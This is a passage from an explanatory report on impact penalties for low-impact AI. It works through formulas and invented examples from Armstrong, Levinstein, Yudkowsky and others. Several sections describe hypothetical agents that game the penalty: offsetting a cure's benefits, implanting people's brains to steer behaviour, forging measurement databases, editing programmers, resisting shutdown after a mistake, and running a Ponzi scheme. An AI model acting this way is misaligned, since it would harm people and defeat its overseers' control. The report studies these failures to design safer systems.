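| 10 | 0.35 | 0.88 | 4 |
| 100 | 0.00003 | over 0.9999 | 40 |

R starts to fall after three variables and is almost zero by 100. A cell's probability can't change by more than the larger of its two values, and with 100 variables even the most likely cell has a probability of only about 1 in 38,000. The maximum measures the change in only one cell, although the AI's influence is spread over a vast number of them. So the billions of variables that Armstrong and Levinstein want for protection would, under their own formula, reduce the penalty to almost nothing. The exception is an AI that makes one exact combination of values likely, for instance by fixing every variable itself. Real variables are partly linked, which slows the fall, but R keeps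 falling as long as each new variable adds some uncertainty of its own.

Designers could try to compensate with a larger μ. With 100 variables, μ would have to be about 38,000 to outweigh a task score of 1, and it would have to grow by a ninth with each variable they added. With a billion variables, μ would have more than 45 million digits.

Total variation has the opposite problem, because it soon comes close to its maximum of 1. If an AI nudges each of a billion such variables from 50% to 50.01%, total variation is already about 0.998, so pushing every variable to 90% could add only 0.002. The sum of shifts would rise from 100,000 to 400 million. Of the three measures, only the sum clearly separates a slight general disturbance from a takeover when the list is long.

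A maximum taken over single variables, which is closer to the diagram of the box, would stay at 0.4 in every row of the table, but it would allow the AI to disturb every other variable just as much without increasing the penalty.

The sum also misses changes in how variables are correlated, which the cells capture. Suppose a hospital's mains supply and backup generator each fail on one day in a hundred, independently, so that both fail on one day in ten thousand. If an AI's work causes them to fail together, the hospital loses all power on one day in a hundred. The probability of the cell "both fail" has risen a hundredfold, but the sum of shifts is zero because neither supply fails more often than before. Designers who use a sum would have to think of every combination that matters, including "both fail", and list each as a separate variable. They would also have to choose the weights. A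 sum is still the better choice for a list of billions of variables, because lengthening the list does not weaken it.

### Importance, detectability and divergence

Armstrong and Levinstein also propose measures that don't need cells. One measures the importance of knowing X. It uses a large set of utility functions (rules that score how good a world is) and a large set of facts compatible with both X and ¬X. R is the largest difference that learning X, instead of ¬X, makes to the expected value of any of these functions, given any selection of the facts. A superintelligent AI might choose the functions so that they probably include whatever people really care about. The designers would have to exclude functions that depend directly on X and put the rest on one scale, since multiplying a function by a thousand multiplies its difference by a thousand.

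The detectability measure comes from *Reduced impact AI*. It rests on the idea that someone who lived in nineteenth-century London and left no trace probably had very little impact. The AI imagines a far more capable version of itself examining a slice of the world 50 years from now to determine whether the AI was ever switched on. This examiner might always succeed if it had all the data, so it sees only a random sample. R is the smallest proportion of the data at which the evidence for or against the AI having been switched on is expected to exceed ten to one. As printed, R has the wrong sign for a penalty, because an AI that is harder to detect requires a larger sample and so has a larger R. Subtracting R would therefore reward an AI for being easy to detect. Using 1 − R would correct this.

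The paper's last group of measures compares the averages, spreads and peaks of the two forecasts, regardless of what the forecasts describe. An unconstrained AI would presumably concentrate the probability on a few futures that suit its goal. But Armstrong and Levinstein cannot rule out that an AI could optimise the world and still produce a forecast with the same overall shape as the baseline.

The Kullback–Leibler divergence, the standard measure of how far apart two forecasts are, averages the logarithm of the ratio between their probabilities. It is infinite here because ¬X has probability 1 in the forecast without the AI and 0 in the forecast with it, which makes the ratio infinite. This is true whatever the AI does, so the divergence cannot distinguish a careful plan from a destructive one. Armstrong and Levinstein suggest Bregman divergences, a family of measures that includes some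 with an upper limit, but leave open whether these would work.

The divergence is infinite because the forecasts cover complete worlds, including the signal in the wire. The paper doesn't apply the divergence to cells, where it would be finite in the example with n variables. It would be about 0.37 per variable, so it would grow with the list as the sum does, and it would also register the hospital's linked power failures. But a cell that was almost impossible without the AI could dominate the total, and nobody can estimate such tiny probabilities well.

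### Lowering μ until the AI acts

A penalty that works perfectly might still leave people with an AI that does nothing. Armstrong and Levinstein consider it unsafe to start with a very large μ and lower it until the AI does something useful. The designers might lower μ a million times while the AI does nothing, then skip the safe range and reach the dangerous one on the next step. *Reduced impact AI* had already warned that most values of μ give either an ordinary maximiser or a very complicated way of doing nothing. Lindner and colleagues add that other common ways of tuning such a coefficient have the same problem.

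Smaller steps do not always help, because there may be no safe range of μ. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a careful plan scores 0.5 on the task with R = 0.3, and a reckless plan scores 1 with R = 0.5. If μ is above 2, both plans are worth less than zero, so the AI does nothing. Just below 2, the reckless plan is worth slightly more than zero and the careful one about −0.1, so the AI goes straight from inaction to the reckless plan. No value of μ would make it choose the careful plan, because that plan has a lower score per unit of penalty.

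This makes a saturating measure especially dangerous. If a careful plan has a total variation of 0.998 and a takeover has 1, the agent won't choose the careful plan at any μ unless that plan achieves more than 99.8% of the takeover's task score.

Armstrong and Levinstein also return to a problem from the 2012 thread. The news that the AI has done anything may itself be a large, predictable effect, in which case no value of μ is safe. They propose exempting the wanted effect from the penalty, because designers usually know what good effect they want far better than they know all the bad effects they fear.

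### Exempting a message

*Reduced impact AI* describes a scenario in which a comet is approaching the Earth and governments have built a giant laser on the Moon, but lack the data to aim it. The AI should supply the coordinates, do nothing else, and switch itself off. Under a plain impact penalty it would withhold the coordinates, because saving the planet is an enormous impact.

The proposed exception is an output channel. Call the AI's message O. The AI compares the world in which it is on and sends O with a world in which it is off and O comes out anyway:

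R = max_w |P(V_w | X, O) − P(V_w | ¬X, O)|

For the second world to be possible, some other system has to produce messages at random when the AI is off. These messages will almost never contain the right coordinates, but that doesn't matter because the formula includes only the cases in which they do. The AI's message can then change the future without any penalty, while everything else the AI does still counts towards the penalty.

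Daniel Dewey found a flaw in the 2013 version. Anyone who saw a coherent message and knew that the signal had failed would conclude that the AI had turned on in some other way, perhaps because of a passing cosmic ray, rather than that noise had produced the message. The baseline would then contain a working AI. Armstrong corrected this by specifying that the noisy gas produced the message.

The exemption does not make the message itself safe. An AI that can send any text could use it to gain influence, so people would have to restrict the message to something like a pair of coordinates. One reader of the 2013 post doubted that this is easy in general. If the range of permitted messages is too small, it may contain no useful answer, and if it is too large, the AI can pursue its goal through the message. For a question such as how to build the laser, there may be no safe range.

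### Exempting an announced success

Another approach is to make a coherent message unsurprising. The designers also put a substitute in the box, such as a person, a simpler chatbot or a whole brain emulation (a computer simulation of a particular person's brain), which answers if the AI stays off. On its own, this only leads the AI to imitate the substitute perfectly, so Armstrong and Levinstein exempt the success of the advice from the penalty, but not its content.

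Suppose people want stock-market advice. If they follow it and are ten times richer a year later, they make an announcement, A, that the AI's advice was good. Among worlds in which A is made, the AI compares those in which it gave the advice with those in which the substitute got lucky. The two groups should otherwise look alike. In one version, the substitute picks one of a thousand stocks at random, and A announces that the chosen stock did better than all the others. Without the AI, A has a probability of 1 in 1,000. The AI makes A likely, but only by giving advice that the substitute could have given. Armstrong and Levinstein call this a probability pump.

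They use the announcement, A, because it is easier to define than being rich. Ordering the AI to bring about A would be very dangerous, since it could get somebody to make the announcement without making anyone rich. When A is used as a condition instead, it only has to be a reliable sign of success in worlds where the AI is off and nobody is trying to fake the announcement.

The idea comes from *The AI, the best human advisor*, a post from July 2015 in which an emulation has three weeks of its own time to find a way to earn its owners ten million dollars. Armstrong assumed it had a 0.1% chance of success and suggested avoiding outcomes less likely than about 1 in 10,000, because improbable successes may happen in very strange ways. A reader replied that choosing this threshold means trading usefulness against risk. Even a well-meaning emulation might, on rare occasions, make its owners rich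 through a plan that also caused a market crash or a civil war. The objection is strong because the comparison covers only the worlds in which the plan succeeded. If most of the ways to become that rich in a year involve a crash, the baseline contains a crash too, and the AI can cause one without penalty.

### Alice, Bob and the asteroid

The paper's most unusual method divides a task between two AIs, Alice and Bob. In its example, an asteroid is heading for the Earth, and a laser can deflect it if given both an x-coordinate and a y-coordinate. If event X happens, Alice turns on and supplies the x-coordinate, and if event Y happens, Bob turns on and supplies the y-coordinate.

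Alice's score and penalty count only in worlds where Bob is off. In those worlds she scores for giving the correct x, and giving it has almost no impact, because the laser misses without the correct y. Worlds where Bob is on add the same amount to the value of each of her plans, so they don't affect which plan is best, even if she is almost sure that he is on. Bob reasons the same way about Alice, so both give correct coordinates and the laser hits the asteroid. According to Armstrong and Levinstein, the penalty still stops each AI from escaping or hiding something dangerous in its answer. They recognise that low-impact AIs might also cause a large harm together.

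Armstrong first described the scheme in April 2015, in *high impact from low impact*. The scheme does not require Alice to believe anything false, though some readers took it for an attempt to trick the AIs and expected an intelligent machine to see through it and give a wrong coordinate. *Utility vs Probability*, an earlier post, explains how to scale an AI's utility so that it acts as though an event had different odds while its beliefs remain accurate. Alice may know that Bob is on, but her goal gives no value to that case.

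Another reader's objection is harder to answer. Alice's penalty is calculated in worlds where the laser misses and the asteroid may well hit, so it includes little or none of the harm that would appear only after the collision. She might run a Ponzi scheme to buy more computing hardware, choosing investors who would not ask for their money before the asteroid arrived. But Bob is on, so the laser works and the scheme harms a world that survives. The same difficulty arises whenever an AI helps to prevent a disaster and the baseline is a world in which the disaster happens.

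Vanessa Kosoy, commenting on the 2017 post, argued that if people have a formal mathematical model of the laser and the asteroid, they could give the problem to a safe AI that only does mathematics. But if the AI has to work out the physics itself, she argued, a "correct" x-coordinate might achieve its result by affecting the world in a way nobody intended.

The scheme also fails if the AIs can move around. A robot whose goals assume that the other is off may meet the other one running. It then has to act on an assumption it can see is false, and its behaviour becomes unpredictable. Designers could instead have Alice write the goals of a robot that does the aiming, but *high impact from low impact continued* points out that she could build one that gives the correct coordinate if Bob is off and does something else entirely if he is on, because her penalty covers only the first case. The paper's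 example is a rule under which nothing happens if Bob is off and a nuclear war starts if he is on.

People would reject such a rule as artificial, but "artificial" is difficult to define for a machine. In July 2015, *Presidents, asteroids, natural categories, and reduced impact* proposed that Alice should describe the robot's goals only in terms of events whose probability changes by less than a factor of 100 depending on whether the other AI is on. The probability of meeting another robot changes by far more than that, so the robot's goals could not refer to such a meeting. A laser that makes a collision ten times less likely stays within the limit. A reader noticed that the limit would also permit a nearly hundredfold rise in the chance of nuclear war. One reply suggested reducing the factor to 2 and exempting an announcement that the asteroid had missed. Armstrong wrote in the post that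 he was not sure the idea was sound, and the paper describes the research as ongoing.

### The impact regulariser

In June 2016, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* presented the idea to machine-learning researchers. The paper, which Christiano co-wrote, cites Armstrong's 2012 post as an informal treatment of the problem. Amodei and colleagues argue that accidents are worth studying without invoking superintelligence, and they describe side effects in terms of reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from rewards. They call the penalty an impact regulariser. In machine learning, a regulariser is a term that discourages a system from going to extremes.

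They write the comparison with the starting state as a distance d(sᵢ, s₀) and define inaction by a passive policy, π_null, where a policy is a rule for choosing actions. Because inaction is not always safe, they also suggest starting from a policy known to be safe, though not very good, and improving it. They also mention giving the agent a fixed budget of impact. In the example of the careful and reckless plans, a budget of 0.4 would make the agent choose the careful plan, which no value of μ could do.

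Amodei and colleagues allow comparing forecasts as well as single states, but the methods that followed compared single states. In 2021, Lindner and colleagues knew of no concrete method that compared probabilities in the way Armstrong and Levinstein had proposed. They thought comparing probabilities was promising because it would avoid the problem with chaos that Armstrong had described in 2012.

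*Concrete Problems* also suggests learning the regulariser instead of defining it. An agent would train on many tasks, with one set of parameters for the task and another for side effects, and designers would reuse the second set on new tasks. This might avoid the need to write a list of variables, if the training tasks included the kinds of damage that mattered later.

Another suggestion is to penalise the agent's influence as well as its effects. For example, designers might not want a cleaning robot to carry a bucket of water into a room full of electronics, even if it doesn't intend to use the water there. One existing measure of influence is empowerment, the maximum amount of information that an agent's actions can carry about its future state. Amodei and colleagues show why penalising empowerment would not work without changes to the measure. A button that cuts the power to a million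 houses counts as only one bit, because the agent can either press it or not. If someone wrote down everything the agent did, the agent would have maximum empowerment with hardly any impact. An agent penalised for empowerment might also break a vase to remove its option of breaking it later.

As a first experiment, they proposed a toy environment in which an agent has to move a block past many vases. The vases would change position every episode, and the reward would not depend on them. If a regularised agent learned to avoid them anyway, researchers could try the method in real environments and then check whether it still worked in completely new applications.

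## 2015–2017: staying close to the baseline by drastic means

An impact penalty depends on how far the listed variables end up from their baseline values, not on how the agent kept them there. Suppose a cure for cancer would leave a country with a million more living people than the baseline. The agent can avoid that deviation by never developing the cure, or by developing it and ensuring that a million other people die. Both plans keep the population at the baseline, but only the second earns the task score.

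The 2012 discussion had already produced two plans of this kind, the nanotechnology that cancels butterfly effects and the oracle that destroys Florida. Yudkowsky's *low impact* describes several more. For the sake of argument, he grants designers a sensible distance between any two outcomes, whether the AI pictures the world as atoms, quarks or moves on a chessboard. They also fix a policy π₀ under which the AI does nothing. The penalty for any other policy π is the expected distance between the two results:

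R(π) = E[distance between the outcome under π₀ and the outcome under π]

The distance in this formula could be the weighted-variable distance. Yudkowsky then asks what a very capable AI would do if it had to cure cancer while minimising R.

### Holding the variables in place

Offsetting means undoing the effects of the agent's own work, including the wanted ones, to return to the baseline. In *low impact*, the AI treats the worldwide death rate as one quantity and, after curing cancer, acts to keep it constant from year to year. An AI that has painted every car pink might similarly obscure people's vision so that nobody notices. In the cancer example, the task score does not prevent the extra deaths, because it counts cured cancers and the people who die in the patients' place die of something else. Each listed consequence of success adds to the penalty R, so the agent gains whenever it can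 cancel one without disturbing something that counts for more. *Designing agent incentives to avoid side effects* also reported offsetting in a simulated test with a vase.

A stasis incentive is a reason for the agent to keep the world on its baseline path. With a starting-state baseline, the extreme case is to freeze all matter. With an inaction baseline, freezing would be a deviation because the world would have gone on changing, so the agent has to make events follow the course it forecast for a world in which it did nothing. Yudkowsky imagines an AI that spreads across galaxies to keep everything outside human bodies as close as possible to its expected state. This lowers the penalty only if the AI's machines prevent more deviation than they cause, which is possible if each machine holds many variables in place and causes few changes itself.

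An AI that carries out several tasks in turn can prepare for stasis in advance. Because everything it does disturbs the weather, it might build a hidden weather-control system while painting the cars. Painting would have disturbed the weather anyway, so the system adds little to the first task's penalty. When the second task begins, the baseline is a world where the AI does nothing further but the system is already running, so the AI's new actions no longer push the weather away from that baseline. Armstrong's rule of counting only predictable changes removes most of the motive for this plan, because an AI that cannot foresee how it will affect the weather has no predicted change to prevent. The rule does not help with death rates, since a cure for cancer would predictably lower them.

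People are harder to keep on a forecast path than the weather, because they react to what the AI does. In another of Yudkowsky's examples, the AI edits its programmers so that they do whatever they would have done if it had received its task and done nothing. They would presumably have looked for a fault in the AI, so the edited programmers keep looking for one while patients recover. An AI with several tasks ahead of it might also influence its programmers to choose lower-impact tasks.

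Armstrong gives the most extreme example of controlling people, in which the AI takes over every human brain. It accepts a deviation in a few variables, such as the amount of metal in people's heads, so that it can direct human behaviour to bring everything else closer to the baseline. This is efficient because thousands of the listed variables, including share prices, air pollution and film awards, depend on what people do. Armstrong adds that manipulation and the creation of subagents (further agents that the first one builds or directs) are very hard to define. Designers therefore cannot easily forbid such plans explicitly.

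An agent can also tamper with the measurements instead of the things they measure. If designers define the death rate as a number in a government database, the agent can cure cancer and write the old number into the database. A critic in *the mathematics of reduced impact* distinguished this from the AI altering itself to believe that the sensor has the correct value.

Whether tampering reduces the penalty depends on how the agent computes R. If the variable is the reading itself, a false reading reduces the penalty as much as a true one. Billions of readings would be more work to forge, but many of them may pass through the same few networks. If the variable is the real death rate and the agent judges plans by its present forecasts, neither forging the database nor deceiving its future self helps, because the agent foresees that the real rate will still be off its baseline. But that agent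 still has to infer the real rate from its sense data, and *low impact* warns that somebody else might interfere with the AI's beliefs about what causes those data.

### When the drastic plan wins

An example with invented numbers shows when an agent would choose to control people. A health service asks for a cure for a common cancer, and any plan that delivers the cure has a task score of 1. Under the modest plan, the agent only publishes the cure, while under the controlling plan it publishes the cure and then puts implants in people's brains. The implants make healthy people keep paying hospitals for treatment, investors trade as they would have without the cure, and enough people take fatal risks to keep the death rate from falling. The table shows each variable's weighted deviation from the inaction baseline.

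| Variable | Modest plan | Controlling plan |
|---|---|---|
| Death rate | 20 | 1 |
| Hospital incomes | 15 | 2 |
| Population | 15 | 1 |
| Share prices | 10 | 1 |
| Metal in people's brains | 0 | 20 |
| Total (R) | 60 | 25 |

With U = u − μR, the plans are worth the following at three values of the penalty coefficient:

| Plan | μ = 0.01 | μ = 0.02 | μ = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
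| Modest | 0.40 | −0.20 | −2.00 |
| Controlling | 0.75 | 0.50 | −0.25 |

With no penalty, the two cures tie at 1 and the agent has no reason to control anybody. Any penalty, however small, breaks the tie in favour of control. The modest plan becomes worse than doing nothing once μ passes 1/60, or about 0.017, while the controlling plan remains worthwhile until μ reaches 0.04. Designers who started with a large μ and slowly lowered it would therefore see the agent go straight from inaction to control.

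A fixed impact budget does not help here, because it can exclude the controlling plan and still permit the modest one only if the controlling plan has the higher penalty. A budget of 40 would exclude the modest plan and permit the controlling one. A budget of 60 or more would permit both and give the agent no reason to prefer the modest plan.

In general, let the modest plan have task score u_m and deviation R_m, and let the controlling plan have u_c and R_c. The agent chooses control over both alternatives when

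R_m − R_c > (u_m − u_c)/μ and μR_c < u_c.

The first condition is that control must reduce deviation enough to make up for any loss on the task. The second is that control must be better than doing nothing. If both plans do the task equally well, the first condition becomes R_c < R_m, and μ does not affect which of the two the agent prefers.

Suppose instead that running everyone's lives takes effort away from the cure, so that the controlling plan scores only 0.8. The agent then chooses the controlling plan when μ is between about 0.006 and 0.032. Below that range it chooses the modest plan, so a weaker penalty would be safer than a stronger one.

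Designers can reverse the original result with one well-chosen variable. Suppose they add the volume of radio signals sent to implants. Only the controlling plan deviates on this variable, by 45. Its total rises to 70, so at μ = 0.01 the plan is worth 0.30, and the agent chooses the modest plan, which is worth 0.40. Multiplying the weight on metal in the brain by 3.25 would have the same effect.

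That protects people against one controlling plan, but the agent chooses among all the plans it can think of. A plan that steers people by persuasion needs neither metal nor radio signals. *low impact* calls this problem the nearest unblocked neighbour. After designers block the best plan, the next best may be a similar one that the definition of impact fails to cover. As the agent becomes more capable, it also finds new ways to offset its effects, such as editing brains so that people do not notice a change.

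The agent is therefore sure to choose the modest plan only if every drastic plan that does the task as well deviates by more than 60. This condition is harder to meet when the task is more valuable. A cure with wider benefits changes more variables, which raises R_m and makes it more likely that some drastic plan deviates less.

### After the first mistake

Christiano's defence, that the agent can always do nothing at no penalty, holds only until the agent has changed something. Suppose that μ is 0.05 and the agent wrongly expects the modest plan to deviate by only 10. The plan then seems to be worth 0.50, so the agent publishes the cure, but the deviation reaches 60. If the agent now stops, its total is 1 − 3 = −2, because stopping does not withdraw the cure and the baseline is still a world that never had it. If it takes control of people and brings the variables back to a deviation of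 25, its total is −0.25. The agent therefore prefers to take control, although it would have done nothing if its original forecast had been accurate.

A stricter penalty makes this worse, because control reduces the deviation by 35 and so earns the agent 35μ. The agent also has a reason to avoid being switched off, since it could no longer correct the variables once it was off.

One commenter on *the mathematics of reduced impact* thought that if an agent needs a large deliberate change to cancel a large accidental one, the penalty must apply at the wrong level. The commenter suggested applying the penalty to the agent's subgoals, though this would require an agent whose subgoals stay clearly defined even as it modifies itself. Another commenter asked how anyone would compute impact so that this made a difference.

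One way is to penalise the change that each step makes, and never reduce the penalty when a later step reverses that change. In the example, publishing the cure moves the variables by 60. Taking control afterwards would move them by another 75, counting both the implants and the return of the other variables towards the baseline. This would raise the total penalty from 60 to 135, so the agent would leave people alone. But it would also have no reason to repair accidental damage, because repairs are changes too. The stepwise inaction baseline, which researchers tested in later experiments, works on a similar principle.

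### Catching the AI before it has control

Armstrong and Levinstein concede in a footnote that an extremely powerful AI could take control of the world and then set the variables to whatever values it wanted. They include so many variables to catch the AI before it starts making sweeping changes. This works only if the penalty covers the takeover itself as well as the orderly world that follows.

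Suppose seizing control causes a deviation of 300 for one year, after which the agent holds the deviation at 25 for 49 years. The modest plan causes a steady deviation of 60. At μ = 0.01, the agent's choice depends on how the penalty counts deviation over time.

| What the penalty counts | Controlling plan's R | Controlling plan's U | Modest plan's U |
|---|---|---|---|
| The final year | 25 | 0.75 | 0.40 |
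| The average over 50 years | 30.5 | 0.695 | 0.40 |
| The worst year | 300 | −2.00 | 0.40 |

Only the worst-year penalty catches the takeover, which supports the 2012 suggestion to penalise the largest deviation at any moment. This rule also removes the motive to offset damage afterwards, since nothing the agent does later can lower a maximum already reached. But a cure's effects appear gradually, so an agent can keep the maximum low by cancelling each one as it appears. A takeover slow enough that the total never exceeds 60 would also receive a smaller penalty than the honest cure.

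Adding variables can make the problem worse. Suppose the designers add 100 economic variables. The cure moves each by 0.5, but an agent in control of everyone can hold each change to 0.1. The modest plan's deviation then rises from 60 to 110, while the controlling plan's rises only from 25 to 35. A new variable helps only if seizing or keeping control disturbs it more than useful work does. Air pressure in Dhaka might meet that condition if a takeover involved heavy industry, but share prices probably would not.

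A critic in the 2012 discussion had raised Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure becomes unreliable once someone has a reason to manipulate it. A defender of the proposal replied that the law applies mainly when the measure is very short compared with what it is supposed to track. The defender therefore suggested collecting more measurements than there are bits in the AI's source code, but admitted that this guarantees nothing. The comparison with source code seems to overlook common causes, because a short program that takes control of people can use them to change any number of measurements.

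The same defender also relied on the bounded task score, which is a good reply to the fear that a paperclip maker will seize the world to make more paperclips. In the health-service example, though, the agent takes control because that lowers the penalty. Control adds nothing to the task score, so bounding the score does not remove the motive.

### Exempting the consequences people want

Most of the modest plan's deviation comes from changes the health service wanted or would gladly accept. If the designers exempt the death rate, hospital incomes and population from the penalty, the modest plan's R falls from 60 to 10 and the controlling plan's falls from 25 to 21. At μ = 0.01, the modest plan is then worth 0.90 and the controlling plan 0.79. With the exemption, the agent prefers the modest plan at every μ below 0.1. Without it, no value of μ would make the agent prefer that plan.

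Exempting the death rate from the penalty also exempts increases in it, so an agent whose work started an epidemic would not be penalised for the deaths. Designers therefore need to exempt particular consequences of the cure, and *low impact* examines how they might describe these.

Exempting everything that follows from the completed task would exempt too much. The AI would no longer need to hide the paint to stop people noticing that their cars are pink. But if it painted the cars with self-replicating machines that went on to consume the neighbourhood, the rule would exempt that too. People accept the first consequence and not the second, and Yudkowsky points out that an AI needs a grasp of human values to recognise this difference. Designers would then lose the simplicity that led them to try limiting impact.

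He considers exempting whatever usually follows from a task from the penalty, a rule that does not mention values. Most ways of painting cars pink lead people to notice the new colour, and only a few release replicating machines, so the rule might exempt the first effect and still penalise the second. It would need a rigorous definition of "most ways", which nobody has given. The rule also gives the wrong answer for an AI that has to shut down a nuclear power plant. People would want the AI to err on the side of preventing any release of radioactivity, not to aim for the disruption that a shutdown typically causes.

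A desired consequence can also be far larger than any side effect. Suppose people use a low-impact AI to reduce the chance that another AI will destroy everything within reach, including distant galaxies. Success changes the expected future of all those galaxies. Unless that change is exempt from the penalty, the AI would have a reason to carry out the plan in the way least likely to work, or even to release randomly generated hostile AIs to restore the earlier level of danger.

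Banning all offsetting would not solve this, because some of it is useful. Yudkowsky describes "abortable plans", which an AI can stop halfway with little lasting effect. For instance, an AI that builds replicating machines to paint a car would give them all a quiet self-destruct option. Using that option offsets the AI's own work, as people would want. Designers have to distinguish undoing damage from undoing benefits, which again depends on which changes people value.

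Operators might only need to approve a short list of consequences. Once they have said that a cure may make people feel healthier and increase the population, the AI could minimise all other effects. Alternatively, it could list a plan's largest effects in order of size and let the operators judge them. In both cases the AI must have no stake in what they approve. Otherwise it might persuade them to approve more, or look for plans whose harmful effects they would approve by mistake.

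Human attention also limits such a procedure. In a discussion under *low impact*, Yudkowsky imagines ten checkers who can each do four detailed checks and forty quick ones a day. With 440 checks a day between them, they would miss a catastrophe that the AI ranks as the thousandth most worrying item. The other participant proposed that the AI should learn to predict which changes people would call problematic. The size of a change could be one clue. If 1% of big changes are important, an AI that can recognise big changes should predict importance at least as well as one that gives every big change a 1% chance of being important.

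Yudkowsky worried that a learned category that nobody fully understood would fail in some odd case once the AI gained new options. This is a serious objection, especially if the AI is searching for plans that merely look low-impact. But his own examples suggest that an exemption needs human judgement, whether the designers write it down or the AI learns it.

### An ideal world as the baseline

If designers know how far the death rate ought to fall, they can put the lower figure into the baseline. Extending this idea gives the kind of baseline Armstrong discusses after a conversation with Krakovna, which is a world, or a set of worlds, with no cancer and no terrible side effects. The agent then has no reason to offset the cure, because keeping the death rate high would move the world further from the baseline.

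Armstrong thought that such a baseline was more dangerous than inaction for another reason. An agent can match the inaction baseline by doing nothing, but nobody can be confident that it can get close to the ideal world. As long as the actual world differs from the ideal, the agent has to accept some kinds of departure to reduce others, and people may neither like nor understand its choices. Armstrong introduced the AI that controls everyone's brains in this context.

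The same numbers show how much protection is lost. Suppose that the world ends up at a distance of 100 from the ideal if the agent does nothing, 60 under the modest plan and 25 under the controlling plan. At μ = 0.05, doing nothing is worth −5, the modest plan −2 and the controlling plan −0.25. The agent therefore takes control, although it did nothing at this μ with the inaction baseline. Raising μ will not stop it, because control leaves the world closer to the ideal than inaction does. An agent with an unreachable baseline is in this position from the start, while an agent with an inaction baseline gets there only after its actions have moved the world.

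In Armstrong's comparison, the controlling plan also won under the inaction baseline at μ = 0.01, so using that baseline does not guarantee safety. He described the approach as closer to "no impact" than to "low impact", which is why it needs special exceptions before the AI can do anything useful. Its advantage is that an accurate agent does nothing when μ is high enough.

Designers can keep that advantage by exempting a range of values instead of setting a target. For example, they could apply no penalty while the death rate is between its inaction value and the lower value they expect from the cure. The agent would still incur no penalty for doing nothing, and it would gain nothing by killing people to cancel the cure. But an epidemic would add to the penalty only once it pushed the death rate above the inaction value, so the agent could cause as many deaths as the cure prevented without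 being penalised. Designers would also still have to decide which way each variable should move, and how far.

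## 2017–2023: choosing the weights

### The temperature of Venus

The right weights depend on what the penalty is for, as Armstrong showed with the average surface temperature of Venus. People would gladly accept a one-degree rise in exchange for an AI's cure for cancer, so a penalty meant to prevent harmful side effects should give that temperature a tiny weight, far below human survival or happiness. But a penalty meant to detect an AI that has become too powerful should give it an enormous weight. Only an immensely powerful AI could affect something so massive and far away, so a large change there would mean that the attempt to limit the AI's impact had failed completely.

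These two sets of weights can rank the same plans in opposite orders. In this invented example, plan P raises human illness by 4 units and does not affect Venus, while plan Q raises human illness and the temperature of Venus by 0.5 units each.

| Purpose of the penalty | Weight on illness | Weight on Venus | Penalty for P | Penalty for Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preventing harm | 10 | 0.1 | 40 | 5.05 |
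| Detecting power | 1 | 100 | 4 | 50.5 |

If both plans do the task equally well, the agent chooses Q under the first set of weights and P under the second. The choice changes when the weight on Venus is seven times the weight on illness, so no single pair of weights can produce both choices.

Adding the two penalties doesn't help, because the result is another weighted sum. Its weights would be 11 and 100.1, giving P a penalty of 44 and Q a penalty of 55.55, so the agent would choose P, which causes eight times as much illness as Q. It would be better to keep the sums separate. Designers could forbid any plan whose detection sum is above 10, which rules out Q, and subtract only the harm sum from the task score. If P's harm sum is greater than its task score, the agent then does nothing, which is reasonable because P makes many people ill and Q heats a planet.

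Detection weights have the advantage that designers can use physics and engineering to set them, by estimating how much power it takes to move each variable. But they cannot replace harm weights, because some disasters take little power. An AI could release a virus that killed millions of people without changing Venus at all.

### Units, scales and double counting

Dividing each difference by the variable's ordinary variation, sᵢ, makes pounds and decibels comparable, but the choice of sᵢ also sets the variable's weight. Suppose a share index typically moves by 1% in a day. If the daily moves are independent, it typically moves by about 16% in a year. A fall of 16% then adds 16 to the penalty if designers use the daily figure for sᵢ, and 1 if they use the yearly one.

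This scaling also makes changes count for more in variables that rarely change. Suppose a country's flu deaths vary by about 10,000 from one winter to the next, while the number of seats on a city council varies by only 0.1. A plan that causes 10,000 extra flu deaths deviates by 1, and a plan that adds one council seat deviates by 10. This may be useful for detecting power, since a change in something that normally stays the same is easy to notice. To prevent harm, designers would have to give flu deaths more than ten times the weight of council seats. If a variable has never changed, its sᵢ is zero and the formula divides by zero. Designers would need to set a minimum for sᵢ, which would then determine how much every very steady variable counts.

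Correlated variables cause another problem, because the sum counts a single event once for every variable it changes. With every weight set to 1, a brief market scare that moves ten share indexes by 1 unit each adds 10 to the penalty, while closing a hospital might move one variable by 5 and add only 5. Equal weights therefore give the most influence to whatever has the most data series, and share prices have far more than loneliness.

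Statisticians have a standard remedy for double counting, the Mahalanobis distance, which takes account of how variables normally move together:

d = √(Δᵀ Σ⁻¹ Δ)

Δ is the list of differences from the baseline, and Σ is a table of how much each variable varies and how closely each pair moves together. If every pair of the ten share indexes has a correlation of 0.9, a joint shift of 1 unit gives a distance of about 1.05, compared with 1 for a single index alone. If two such indexes move by 1 unit in opposite directions, the distance is about 4.5, because this rarely happens. The method is again better suited to detection than to preventing harm, since an unusual combination is suspicious but not necessarily bad. It is also impractical for a very long list, since a billion variables form about 5 × 10¹⁷ pairs. Past correlations may also not hold once a powerful AI is acting.

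### Variables that are not on the list

A variable that designers leave out has a weight of zero. In the traffic example, leaving the night noise in Mill Lane off the list would raise the lorry plan's value from 52 to 64 and the traffic lights' value from 57 to 59, so the agent would choose the lorry plan.

*Consequences of Misaligned AI*, by Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, shows how much harm a robot can do if it keeps optimising an objective that leaves something out. In their model, L attributes describe the world, and a person wants more of each. Resources are limited, so the attributes cannot all keep rising, and each has a lowest possible value. The person gives the robot an objective that includes only some of the attributes, and the robot gradually changes the world to maximise that objective.

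Their example is a system that recommends content to users. The designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, and their utility is the sum of the four values. The squares of these values can add up to at most 100. Revenue is easy to measure, engagement and diversity are harder and more costly to measure, and well-being is extremely difficult. The designers put only revenue and engagement into the system's objective. The table shows one possible path, with starting values that this report chose for easy arithmetic.

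| Stage | Revenue and engagement (each) | Diversity and well-being (each) | System's objective | Real utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Best point | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Later | 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| End | 7.07 | 0 | 14.14 | 14.14 |

The system increases real utility at first, but between that peak and the end, real utility falls by nearly 6 while the system's objective rises by about 4.

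Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the world settles at some state, every omitted attribute will be at its lowest possible value. Otherwise the robot could lower an omitted attribute slightly further and use the freed resources to raise an attribute its objective includes. They also prove that real utility can fall without limit if pushing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or undesirable, and if at least one omitted attribute can fall low enough. In the table, the damage stops at 14.14 because diversity and well-being cannot fall below zero.

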